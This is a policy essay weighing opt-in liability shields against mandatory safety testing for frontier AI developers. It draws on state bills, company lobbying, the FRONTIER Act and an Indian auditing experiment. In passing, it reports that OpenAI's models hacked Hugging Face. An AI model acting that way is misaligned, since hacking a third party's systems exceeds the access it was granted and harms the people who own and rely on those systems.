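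In April 2026 OpenAI went further than its Action Plan submission and backed SB 3444, the Illinois shield bill. Wired, in a report that Miller reproduced, called this a shift in strategy, because OpenAI had until then mostly opposed bills that might have made developers liable. According to Munis, a spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

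By mid-May OpenAI had disavowed the shield, explaining that "some took it as an endorsement of a no liability framework", as Miller quotes it. Its spokesperson's April statement had indeed praised the bill without mentioning lawsuits. But the shield was the bill's central provision, as PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* noted. The safety documents were only conditions for getting it, so it is hard to see what else in the bill a developer could have been supporting.

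OpenAI then endorsed Illinois's audit bill, SB 315. In July, Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* for "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that give companies something close to a national standard before Congress acts. He wanted the laws to require a published safety framework, incident reports and independent audits, and he warned against "policy creep" beyond these. He also thought states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

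In August, a month after its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", including common testing requirements and independent assessments. He endorsed four California bills, including SB 813, and acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously supported some of them. He wrote that the company had reconsidered because of the recent jump in what its models could do.

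OpenAI gave up little by endorsing SB 813, since the legislature had already passed the bill and Newsom signed it on the day of the endorsement. Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", without mentioning that the company had lobbied against it a year earlier. Still, Lehane's position had changed substantially since the Action Plan submission. He now wanted Congress to make testing compulsory, and he didn't ask for protection from lawsuits in either of his 2026 posts.

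OpenAI had other reasons to want rules by then. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company doing so may want to reassure investors after a widely reported hack. Strict rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the monitoring OpenAI proposed for California could create a "moat" around established companies, because newer ones would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

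Lehane's September proposal partly answers the objection, since he would apply the duties only to the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier. A start-up could ignore them until it reached the frontier, but would then face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. Kimura accepted that the rules might be both good for OpenAI and necessary for safety.

### Anthropic's preference for disclosure

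Anthropic has been more consistent. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, saying it would prefer federal rules but advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It liked the bill because it relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that Anthropic disliked in SB 1047. That December, Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) praised the act for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement their safety measures.

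Anthropic accepts regulation but prefers the kind that would let Tarn write its own testing plan. Such a law also suits its business. Anthropic was already publishing a safety framework, so SB 53 required relatively little more of it while making large competitors publish frameworks too.

In April 2026, Anthropic opposed SB 3444, a bill backed by OpenAI that would have removed liability for some harms. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told Munis that transparency legislation should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. As the bill stood that month, it would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

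The disagreement was short. SB 3261 became SB 315, according to Miller, and by mid-May OpenAI had joined Anthropic in endorsing it.

### Trade associations against the laboratories

Trade associations have often opposed laws that the leading laboratories accept. The Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress were lobbying against SB 53 when Anthropic endorsed it, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that SB 315 in Illinois faced "a fierce tech lobby" that did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. It also attributes the loss of New York's audit requirement to months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence.

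One likely reason is that trade associations represent many companies that don't train frontier models. A large laboratory that already tests its models may tolerate an annual audit and welcome a law that holds its competitors to the same standard. A software company that only builds on other firms' models gains much less from such a law and may fear that legislators will extend it later.

CCIA, which represents technology companies in Washington, has concentrated on the cost of differing state laws. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding them would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, with about $561 billion of that coming from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It is also weak evidence about frontier safety laws,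 because CCIA was counting state AI bills of every kind. There were 1,134 of these in 2025, and states had enacted 131.

In May 2026 CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, arguing that it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

### Advocates who would trade away liability

Fathom argued most persistently for offering liability protection in exchange for voluntary testing. In October 2025, after SB 813 had stalled, its co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* that he wanted more state legislators to introduce the model. He expected two similar bills in other states soon, and a revised California bill with a different type of legal protection. Companies that opted into certification in a particular area, such as children's safety, would gain protection from some legal risk. Freedman argued that certifying bodies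 would appear whatever legislators did, but would work better if legislators set specific targets for them.

Fathom kept supporting SB 813 after McNerney removed the legal protection, so it evidently thought independent assessment was worth having even without that protection. Fathom had also proposed itself as a possible certifier, and a market for assessments could bring it work with or without legal protection.

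The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, also accepted a trade. Daniel Kokotajlo, its policy lead, wrote in June 2025 that his team had advised Senator Lummis's office on the RISE Act, the federal shield for errors in professional use, and "tentatively" endorsed it, according to VentureBeat. Kokotajlo valued the push towards openness but had three reservations:

- A company could keep its specifications secret by giving up the immunity.
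- The 30 days that a company had to update its documents might be too long in a crisis.
- Companies might black out too much in the name of intellectual property, so he suggested that they should have to explain how each redaction served the public interest.

The last two were drafting problems that Lummis could have fixed. The first applies to any voluntary exchange, and it matters most for the companies with the most to hide. If Tarn's specification contained instructions that would embarrass it in front of regulators and customers, and Tarn expected few lawsuits from doctors' patients, it would keep the specification secret and risk being sued. Kokotajlo's endorsement therefore depended on the immunity being valuable enough for developers to want it.

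### Advocates who would not

Secure AI Project, another AI safety group, opposed the Illinois shield. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, told Wired there was "no reason existing AI companies should be facing reduced liability". He said that when the group polled people in Illinois on whether AI companies should be exempt from liability, 90% were opposed. Wisor's account, which Miller reproduces, doesn't include the poll's exact wording, sample size or dates.

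The poll question, as he described it, also left out the conditions SB 3444 attached to its shield. People who dislike exemptions in general might be more willing to accept one for a company that had passed an independent inspection. The poll is reasonable evidence that an unconditional shield would be unpopular, but it is little evidence of how people would view a scheme like Ball's.

Secure AI Project has also polled Massachusetts voters about mandatory rules for AI developers. Respondents generally supported nine rules, including reporting urgent safety problems within 24 hours, protecting employees who raise concerns, and penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026). These closely resemble the rules in SB 53, so the group wants developers to face both such a law and ordinary lawsuits.

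Lawyers for injured people reached a similar view of liability shields from a different starting point. Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the defence in SB 813, and its members earn their living from the lawsuits that a shield would prevent. Encode's only support for SB 813 on the public record came in a year when the bill no longer restricted lawsuits.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants audits to be mandatory for every frontier developer. Nat Purser, its director of US policy, argued in December 2026 that "it's harder to conduct oversight" of models as they become more powerful, and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) quotes her as more optimistic about federal regulation than a year earlier, partly because states had been passing laws.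 AVERI's verification work would presumably matter more if the law required audits, but its interest is less direct than that of Fathom, which hopes to become a certifier.

Some campaigners think neither testing design goes far enough. A new group called Irreplaceable started a seven-figure campaign in December to halt all frontier AI development, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence.

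### Preemption as the price of accepting duties

The industry has bargained in Congress mostly over preemption. A liability shield takes away victims' legal claims, while preemption, as the leading House bill proposes it, takes power away from state legislatures. Tarn could therefore be exempt from every state AI safety law and still lose the hospital's lawsuit.

The bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with other members in July 2026. It would require frontier developers to publish model cards, manage risks under a written framework, hire independent auditors and report incidents, with duties that vary by company size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers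 in risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The bill would preserve generally applicable laws, state protections for minors, and rules for businesses and people who use AI. Ordinary negligence law is generally applicable, so the hospital could probably still sue, although developers might argue otherwise.

In June, the sponsors had met resistance to an earlier draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A letter from 203 state legislators in 42 states warned that technology companies would use the override in court to strike down other state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns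 against the power of large technology companies, made the same argument about chatbot safety and civil rights laws. It published surveys from both sponsors' districts showing what it called "widespread opposition". The survey in Obernolte's district covered 866 likely voters, with a margin of error of 3.3%. That margin accounts for chance, but not for bias that may come from a group wording questions about a bill it opposes.

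On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the restriction into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The change would greatly reduce what companies gain. Suppose the federal law required Tarn to hire an auditor once a year, and a state later wanted an audit every three months. The state probably could not require this under the original text, but with a floor it could, and Tarn would have to satisfy both governments. A large developer might still accept the federal duties because it supports them or expects states to copy them, but it would no longer get a single set of rules in return.

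The two sides may be closer than this suggests. At a debate in December 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective and that he wanted a harmonised national approach. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, thought federal law could also provide consistency, but only if Congress matched the strongest state protections. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, wanted Washington to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept control of issues like fraud and children's safety. He objected to a three-year freeze, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

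Fiefia had already failed to pass a Utah bill that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as California does. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. That same year, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed similar laws in other states.

The administration has also tried to override state laws without Congress, through the December 2025 executive order and a proposed policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission. Butler argues that neither the president nor the commission has that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). OpenAI had conceded in a footnote to its Action Plan submission that preempting state laws would need an act of Congress. If Butler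 is right, companies that want preemption have to bargain for it with legislators, who can ask for safety duties in return.

### The voluntary White House accord

In September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with the heads of six companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, but leaves room for later regulation. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing", according to AP.

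The accord gives signatories no advantage in court for keeping their promises and imposes no legal penalty for breaking them. If Tarn signed, it would still have the same reason to avoid a test that might produce damaging evidence. The accord could affect a lawsuit indirectly by making outside audits standard practice among developers.

Signing the accord did not commit the companies to opposing legislation. Three weeks earlier, Lehane had written that voluntary industry standards should "complement—not replace" compulsory federal rules. But Trump, who has objected to anything that might hold the industry back, can now point to the accord when others call for such rules. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but they have not agreed among themselves on whether a federal law should override state laws.

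## Is an opt-in system lighter and quicker to adapt?

Supporters of liability shields also argue that an opt-in system would work better than a government regulator. Ball, who makes the fullest case, argues that government agencies are slow and underfunded, that thresholds written into law soon go out of date, that competing verification organisations would find better ways to check developers, and that developers would share more with a private body they trusted. Most of these are reasons to use private verification organisations, which a mandatory system could also use.

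### Could a government agency keep up?

Ball expects that anyone overseeing frontier AI will have to use it, for example to write new tests automatically or monitor developers. Private firms generally take up new technology sooner than agencies do, and he thinks it would be risky to rely on an agency to innovate. He also doubts that Congress would fund such an agency properly. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on advanced AI chips. Both parties have often supported the controls, but when Ball wrote in 2025, the bureau was still short of money and using outdated computer systems. He notes that philanthropists already want to pay for AI governance.

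Ball is more cautious about expertise. Fixed pay scales and slow hiring can keep specialists out of government, but he accepts that the British and American AI safety institutes had recruited able people. He therefore doesn't count hiring among the problems unique to government.

Private verification would not remove the need for capable officials either, because someone has to judge whether the verification organisations are doing a good job. One of the main inspirations for Ball's proposal was *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They accept that governments would need more technical staff and reliable funding for oversight, but argue that the job might still be easier because officials could supervise five or ten private regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies. The saving would be much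 smaller for frontier AI, which has so few developers that officials might have almost as many verification organisations to supervise as companies.

Ball also worries that every profession AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers and doctors, would lobby a single regulator with broad powers over AI. They might persuade the regulator to require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with their work. This is a good argument against giving one agency broad powers, but a weaker one against a law like SB 53, which deals mainly with catastrophic risk. Ball's remedy is to keep his commission's powers narrow, and legislators could do the same with a regulator.

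### Thresholds that go out of date

Ball sees two problems with the computing thresholds in most frontier AI laws. A threshold that covers only the leading developers today will cover smaller ones in a few years, and some of them may struggle to comply. Developers can also make progress in ways the threshold doesn't measure. Reasoning models, for example, get much of their ability from further training of an existing model. Ball says many thresholds would have missed these models even though they were plainly at the frontier.

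He would regulate the company instead of the model, but a mandate can do that too, and SB 53's revenue test already exempts start-ups from its main duties. A rich company that reached the frontier with less computing power than the act's threshold would still fall outside the act. To narrow that gap, legislators counted the computing power used in later training towards the total, as well as that used in the original run.

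The act also requires California's technology department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether legislators should update the definitions. The recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts on them, which could take a year or more. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend the AI Act's computing threshold without a new law.

One advantage of Ball's opt-in scheme is that a small company could stay out if legislators defined the frontier badly. Under a mandate, it might have to comply with rules not meant for it.

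### Duties that last longer than the details

Legislators can also write a general duty into law and leave the details to a document that is easier to revise. The AI Act does this by requiring state-of-the-art protocols and setting out the details in the code of practice, so the legal standard should rise as testing methods improve.

Aircraft software is regulated similarly in the United States. RTCA, a private nonprofit, publishes a detailed standard, and the Federal Aviation Administration accepts it as one way for a manufacturer to show that it meets the legal safety rules.

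China put a mandate in place quickly. Its rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and by the following year a national standards committee had turned them into numerical tests. Developers must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Hadfield and Clark, who describe these rules, say that nobody yet knows how the rules will affect the quality or cost of AI systems. Many of the rules concern what a model may say, and a test of refusals would not show whether a model could hack into a water utility. China's government also has powers over companies that an American regulator would lack. Still, the example suggests that compulsory rules need not be slow.

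Voluntary standards may be easier to revise. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell published an outline for AI legislation that relied on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported using NIST standards because NIST usually develops its guidance with industry, continually revises it and keeps it voluntary. It argued that making such standards compulsory, or requiring an audit before release, could create an "FDA for AI". Companies would probably fight harder over each revision if breaking the standard were illegal. The aviation approach reduces this problem by letting a manufacturer show in some other way that its software is safe.

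Relying on outside standards has other weaknesses. Hadfield and Clark found that under the International Organization for Standardization's requirements for managing AI systems, a company must set its own objectives and document how it pursues them. Tarn could comply without learning whether its model could attack a waterworks. Most of the experts who write such standards work for the companies that will use them. The public has to buy copies, and Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 standards under a licence that forbade sharing.

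Detailed wording is harder to satisfy with poor work than general wording, but it goes out of date sooner. Ball's verification organisations would face the same problem, although they could probably rewrite a standard faster than a legislature could.

### Competing regulators that companies have to hire

Ball thinks competition would help private bodies adapt. Some might specialise in open models or robotics, and others might develop automated tests. But Hadfield and Clark proposed competing private regulators as part of a mandate. In what they call a regulatory market, a government decides what result it wants, licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it, and requires companies to buy their services. Companies can choose and switch regulators. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on the level of safety, because each has to meet the government's goal to keep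 its licence. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the first version of the proposal, the main difference from self-regulation was that the government, not the industry, set the goal.

They sketch how this would work for red-teaming (adversarial testing). The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would judge license applicants against a general principle, such as whether a company's approval of a model justifies "high confidence" that attackers could not use it to help make biological weapons. The group would decide what counts as high confidence and could raise its expectations as attacks improved. Tarn would have to take part, but the rules could still change quickly.

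Ball also wants his opt-in scheme to compete with ordinary tort law, so that developers can leave if the verification organisations become too burdensome. This would put pressure on the organisations to avoid pointless paperwork, but it would reward them for being lenient, since developers, not the people their models might harm, decide whether to stay.

Both proposals need some way to tell good private regulators from bad ones. Officials can count crashes among the self-driving cars that each regulator oversees, but a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would be too rare for that. Suppose one regulator's clients together have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a less careful rival's clients have a 3% chance. The first regulator has about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years, and the second has about a 74% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would give officials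 little evidence about which was better. They would have to judge the quality of the work directly, so the government would still need experts.

### Would developers share more by choice?

Developers risk an antitrust investigation if they exchange safety information directly, so Ball thinks they need a trusted intermediary. He fears they would share less with a government agency, which might use the information against them or let another regulator see it. His example of a private alternative is the Frontier Model Forum, which announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025.

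The Forum's agreement suggests that a private intermediary can work. But it didn't depend on certificates or legal protection, so it is weak evidence that developers need such protection before they will share information. A voluntary arrangement also lets the company with the most to hide stay out, as Kokotajlo pointed out about the RISE Act.

A liability shield could still make developers more candid, because a protected company has less to fear from a bad test result. But that candour would come from the legal protection rather than the freedom to opt out, so a legislature could require the test and still limit how claimants may use the result.

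### What each design would cost

Ball expects private bodies to set and enforce rules more cheaply than government, and Hadfield and Clark think their model might need less public money than ordinary regulation, but none of them gives figures. An opt-in scheme can also be expensive for the state, as California's legislative staff expected SB 813's commission, since abandoned, to be.

An opt-in scheme should usually be lighter for the developer, because it can decline when testing would cost more than the liability shield is worth to it. Under a mandate, Tarn would have to pay for testing either way. The assessment is no cheaper under the opt-in scheme. If Tarn declines, it saves money because nobody assesses its model, and if it opts in, part of its gain comes at the expense of people who can no longer sue it.

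### Why a paid verification organisation might go easy

A verification organisation that depends on fees from the companies it checks has a reason to keep them happy. Suppose it earns $6 million a year from all its clients, including $1 million from Tarn, a company that should fail its check. If the organisation fails Tarn, it loses Tarn's fee to a more lenient rival. If it passes Tarn and the government finds out, it loses its licence and the whole $6 million. Counting only one year's fees, it does better by passing Tarn unless the chance of being caught is above one in six.

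The temptation to go easy on clients is greater in a small market. An organisation with two clients, each paying $1 million, would do better by going easy unless its chance of being caught was above 50%. Hadfield and Clark warn that a market with two or three developers could hardly support competing regulators, and the frontier AI market may be nearly that small.

Under Ball's proposal, all of a lax organisation's clients could lose their protection. That would give Tarn a reason to avoid an organisation with a bad reputation, but only if the commission checked the organisation's work closely enough to discover the problem. Hadfield and Clark give two examples of what can happen without close oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had legal protection from liability for errors in their ratings and no formal government oversight. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX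 crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems and lacked the money to supervise it properly.

### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether different incentives would make auditors more honest. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

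The rules for auditors seemed strict, but the regulator rarely examined their reports closely because it assumed they were unreliable. Auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, and they could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report and cancel its reports on other factories, which is close to the collective penalty Ball proposes. Factories said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors therefore probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

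The researchers studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. They left 240 under the existing system and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory in the first year.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
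- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the reported figures fell just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to make such false reports. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the old system's problem was mainly its incentives, not a shortage of honest auditors.

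About six months after the last audits, the factories with the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. These had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for the worst violations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about three percentage points, which could have been chance.

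Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced about $7,300 in benefits, but they call these figures tentative. They could not tell which of the four changes mattered most, though they found signs that the accuracy payments helped. They also note that the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if the experiment had lasted longer.

### From factories to AI models

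The basic conflict of interest also applies to AI. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its auditor. Under Ball's scheme, Tarn would choose and pay its verification organisation, as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors under the old system. SB 813's ban on payment by result is useful, but Tarn could still hire a different organisation the next year.

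A strong shield would make the conflict worse. Even at the lower of the earlier odds, protection from the waterworks claim was worth about six times the largest fine under Illinois's SB 315. Tarn would have much more reason to pressure an organisation whose certificate defeated lawsuits than an auditor whose report only helped it avoid a fine. Losing the certificate would also be a heavier punishment for unsafe work than a fine, if the organisation was willing to withdraw it.

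The remedies used in Gujarat are harder to apply to AI testing. In Gujarat, everyone agreed on what to measure, the law set a limit, and a second team could repeat a reading about ten days later. Rerunning a sample of Tarn's tests on the same version of the model would probably expose invented or selectively reported results. It would not show whether Tarn had run the right tests, or whether a more skilful attacker would have succeeded where the testers failed.

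Random assignment would also be less effective with only a few verification organisations, each of which might need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year where getting to know a client is expensive. A central fund would be simpler, since a state could charge every covered developer a fee and pay the verification organisations itself.

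Mandatory schemes can have these problems too. The corrupt system in Gujarat was mandatory, and about 30% of the factories in the study did not submit a report in a given year, though some of them disputed that they had to. Illinois could end up with the same conflict of interest, because developers there will also hire their own auditors.

Legislators could adopt the Gujarat reforms under either design, but the reforms suit a mandate better. Tarn might not opt in if a state assigned it a verification organisation at random and rewarded that organisation for finding problems.

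## Is the exchange a giveaway?

A legislature that offers developers a liability shield in return for safety work gives up other people's legal claims instead of public money. Those people don't yet know they will have claims, so they take no part in the bargaining. The exchange is a giveaway if developers would have done the work anyway, or if the work prevents less harm than the threat of lawsuits would have.

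### When would a developer join?

Suppose Tarn expects to pay $40 million a year in damages if it stays outside the scheme. The shield would remove 75% of that, or $30 million, while joining would cost $20 million a year in testing, certification and delay, so Tarn would join and come out $10 million ahead. If it expected to pay only $20 million in damages, the shield would save it $15 million, and it would stay out. Tarn would break even at just under $27 million a year in expected damages.

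A developer generally joins if *s* × *D* is greater than *C*, where *D* is its expected damages, *s* is the share the shield removes, and *C* is the cost of joining. Stronger liability therefore makes developers more likely to join, but it also increases the compensation that victims give up. If Tarn expected to pay $300 million a year, it would still do only $20 million worth of safety work, but victims would give up $225 million in expected compensation instead of $30 million.

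Legislators must set the terms without knowing which of these cases applies. The cases could differ widely, as the odds for the waterworks suit showed. If courts later decide that developers owe a broad duty to strangers, a shield that seemed a small concession when it passed will turn out to be a very large one. An expiry date would limit the damage by letting legislators renegotiate.

The public gets something back if the safety work prevents harm. Suppose Tarn's models cause $100 million of harm a year, and victims recover $40 million of it because the other claims fail or nobody brings them. Victims bear the remaining $60 million. Under the shield they recover only a tenth of their losses, so they bear $90 million if the harm stays the same. The safety work has to prevent at least a third of the harm for victims as a group to be no worse off than before.

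The test is easier to pass if compensation is left out, because compensation moves money from Tarn to its victims without changing the total loss. The scheme is then worthwhile if it prevents more harm than the $20 million it costs. Savings in legal fees would lower that threshold further. So if the work prevented a quarter of the harm, the scheme would make society richer overall but leave victims poorer.

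The cost of joining also determines who joins. A developer that already runs most of the required tests might pay only $2 million more to qualify, and would get the same $30 million of protection. A careless rival that had to build a safety team from scratch might stay out because joining would cost it $35 million. The scheme would then attract the companies that needed it least. The careless rival could still be sued, but nobody would have tested its models.

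### Would it stay careful after joining?

Suppose Tarn's engineers propose a further precaution, such as a team that reviews suspicious accounts at night. It would cost $3 million a year and cut expected damages by $8 million, from $40 million to $32 million. Without a shield, Tarn would adopt it and save a net $5 million. With the shield, Tarn would bear only a quarter of any damages, so the precaution would save it $2 million, less than the $3 million cost. Tarn would therefore skip it, and the people it would have protected would be worse off by at least $8 million a year.

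An obvious remedy is to add the precaution to the certifier's standard. Tarn would then lose the whole shield if it skipped the precaution, which is a much stronger incentive than the $8 million had been. A shield therefore gives developers strong reasons to do whatever the standard lists and weakens their reasons to do anything else. *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of SB 813, predicted a "check-the-box" approach to safety, and the arithmetic supports that prediction. How much this matters depends on how many useful precautions a certifier would miss. For frontier models, the number could be large, because developers often discover new abilities late.

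Legislators could also offer a smaller shield, but on these figures no fixed percentage would lead Tarn both to join and to keep taking the precaution. The precaution is worthwhile for Tarn only if the shield removes less than 62.5% of damages. Outside the scheme, Tarn would pay $35 million a year, which is $32 million in damages plus $3 million for the precaution. Its total cost inside would be higher than that unless the shield removed more than 62.5%. If joining cost $15 million, a shield that removed between about 47% and 62% of damages would achieve both aims.

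A better solution is to let victims defeat the protection by showing that Tarn skipped a reasonable precaution. Suppose that skipping it creates a 10% chance that Tarn loses its protection and owes full damages. The table gives Tarn's total yearly cost, including damages, the precaution and the cost of joining.

| | Skips the precaution | Takes the precaution | What Tarn does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stays out** | $40 million | $35 million | Takes it |
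| **Joins; protection is certain** | $30 million | $31 million | Skips it |
| **Joins; 10% chance of losing protection if it skips** | $33 million | $31 million | Takes it |

In the last case, Tarn joins, takes the precaution and still saves $4 million compared with staying out. Even a one-in-30 chance of losing protection would be enough to persuade Tarn to take the precaution, because skipping it would risk $30 million of protection to save $1 million.

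Most of the shields that legislators have considered would not create even that small chance. Under Ball's framework, a developer loses protection for gross negligence, and a company that has no night review team when its competitors don't have one either has probably not been grossly negligent. A court would be even less likely to call it reckless, which was the test in Illinois's SB 3444. The presumption in the May 2025 version of SB 813 was much weaker, because any contrary evidence could rebut it. It would have kept Tarn careful, but it might have removed only a few per cent of Tarn's expected damages, which would not be enough for Tarn to pay $20 million.

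The useful range lies between those extremes. A statute could protect a certified developer unless victims prove by clear and convincing evidence that it ignored a precaution it knew to be worthwhile. But the closer the exception comes to covering ordinary carelessness, the less the shield adds to ordinary negligence law, under which a careful company already has a good defence. Such a shield mainly protects a careful company from a jury that wrongly finds it careless. A company that expects many such mistakes would accept testing to get that protection.

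A certifier's power to withdraw the certificate has a weaker effect. Skipping the precaution saves Tarn $1 million a year under the shield, and a year outside the scheme would cost it $5 million more than a year inside. Tarn would therefore take the precaution only if it thought that skipping it carried more than a 20% chance of losing the certificate for a year. The certifier might also lack grounds to withdraw the certificate if its standard never mentioned the precaution, whereas a court, hearing the case after the harm, can consider any precaution.

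These sums assume that Tarn could pay whatever it owed, which would not be true of a catastrophe.

### Paying for what the law already requires

A legislature gains nothing by offering a liability shield in exchange for work that another law already requires. Published safety reports are now the clearest example. When Ball published his framework in April 2025, no American law made frontier developers publish anything about their safety practices. His list of worthwhile safeguards included publishing information about a model's characteristics, evaluations and risks, and about how the developer manages those risks. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish most of that information.

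The leading developers were publishing safety frameworks before California's SB 53 required them, so even in 2025 the condition would have changed little at those companies. When Senator Cunningham filed SB 3444 in February 2026, Illinois would have been giving up its residents' claims over mass casualties largely in return for documents that SB 53 already required. But SB 53 does not require a framework from developers with revenue of $500 million or less, and it does not cover an attack that a criminal directs step by step. A shield conditional on reports that filled those gaps would have brought Illinois a small benefit.

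A condition that duplicates the law also makes joining almost free. If *C* is close to zero, every developer joins, including one that expects only $1 million in damages. The scheme with the most participants could therefore achieve the least, so legislators should not treat high participation as a sign of success.

A duplicate condition has one reasonable defence. Tarn might accept SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation as the cost of breaking a promise in its framework, but it would be much less willing to risk $30 million of protection. However, a legislature that wanted to punish broken promises more severely could raise the penalty, which would cost victims nothing.

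Other items on Ball's list would still pass the test, at least in part. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to check its training data for security vulnerabilities, monitor users for illicit requests, give the government models to test before release, or share usage data with people studying the labour market. But other laws are reducing the number of useful conditions. A company that sells in Europe must already conduct adversarial testing, and from January 2028 large developers in Illinois will have to hire an auditor every year. Offering a liability shield in return for an annual audit would therefore be a good exchange in 2026 but a poor one in 2028, unless the audit went further than the one in Illinois.

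Environmental regulators have a rule for this problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives certain penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Stafford (2008), in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, lists the nine conditions for a full waiver, one of which is that no law, permit or settlement required the process that uncovered the violation. A similar clause in an AI shield would exclude any safety work that state or federal law already required, and the exclusion would grow as new laws passed. Developers would then have a further reason to lobby against new mandates, because each one would remove protection from work that had previously earned it.

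The EPA's other conditions are also much stricter than those in the AI bills. The company has to disclose the violation within 21 days of finding it, normally correct it within 60 days, repair any harm, and take steps to prevent a repeat. The waiver does not apply to a violation that caused serious harm. It also covers only the punitive part of the penalty, so a company that saved $200,000 by not testing its waste still owes the $200,000. The strongest AI shields, by contrast, would have cancelled compensation for harm, and the Illinois shield would have done so only where the harm was very large.

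### What happened when states protected environmental audits

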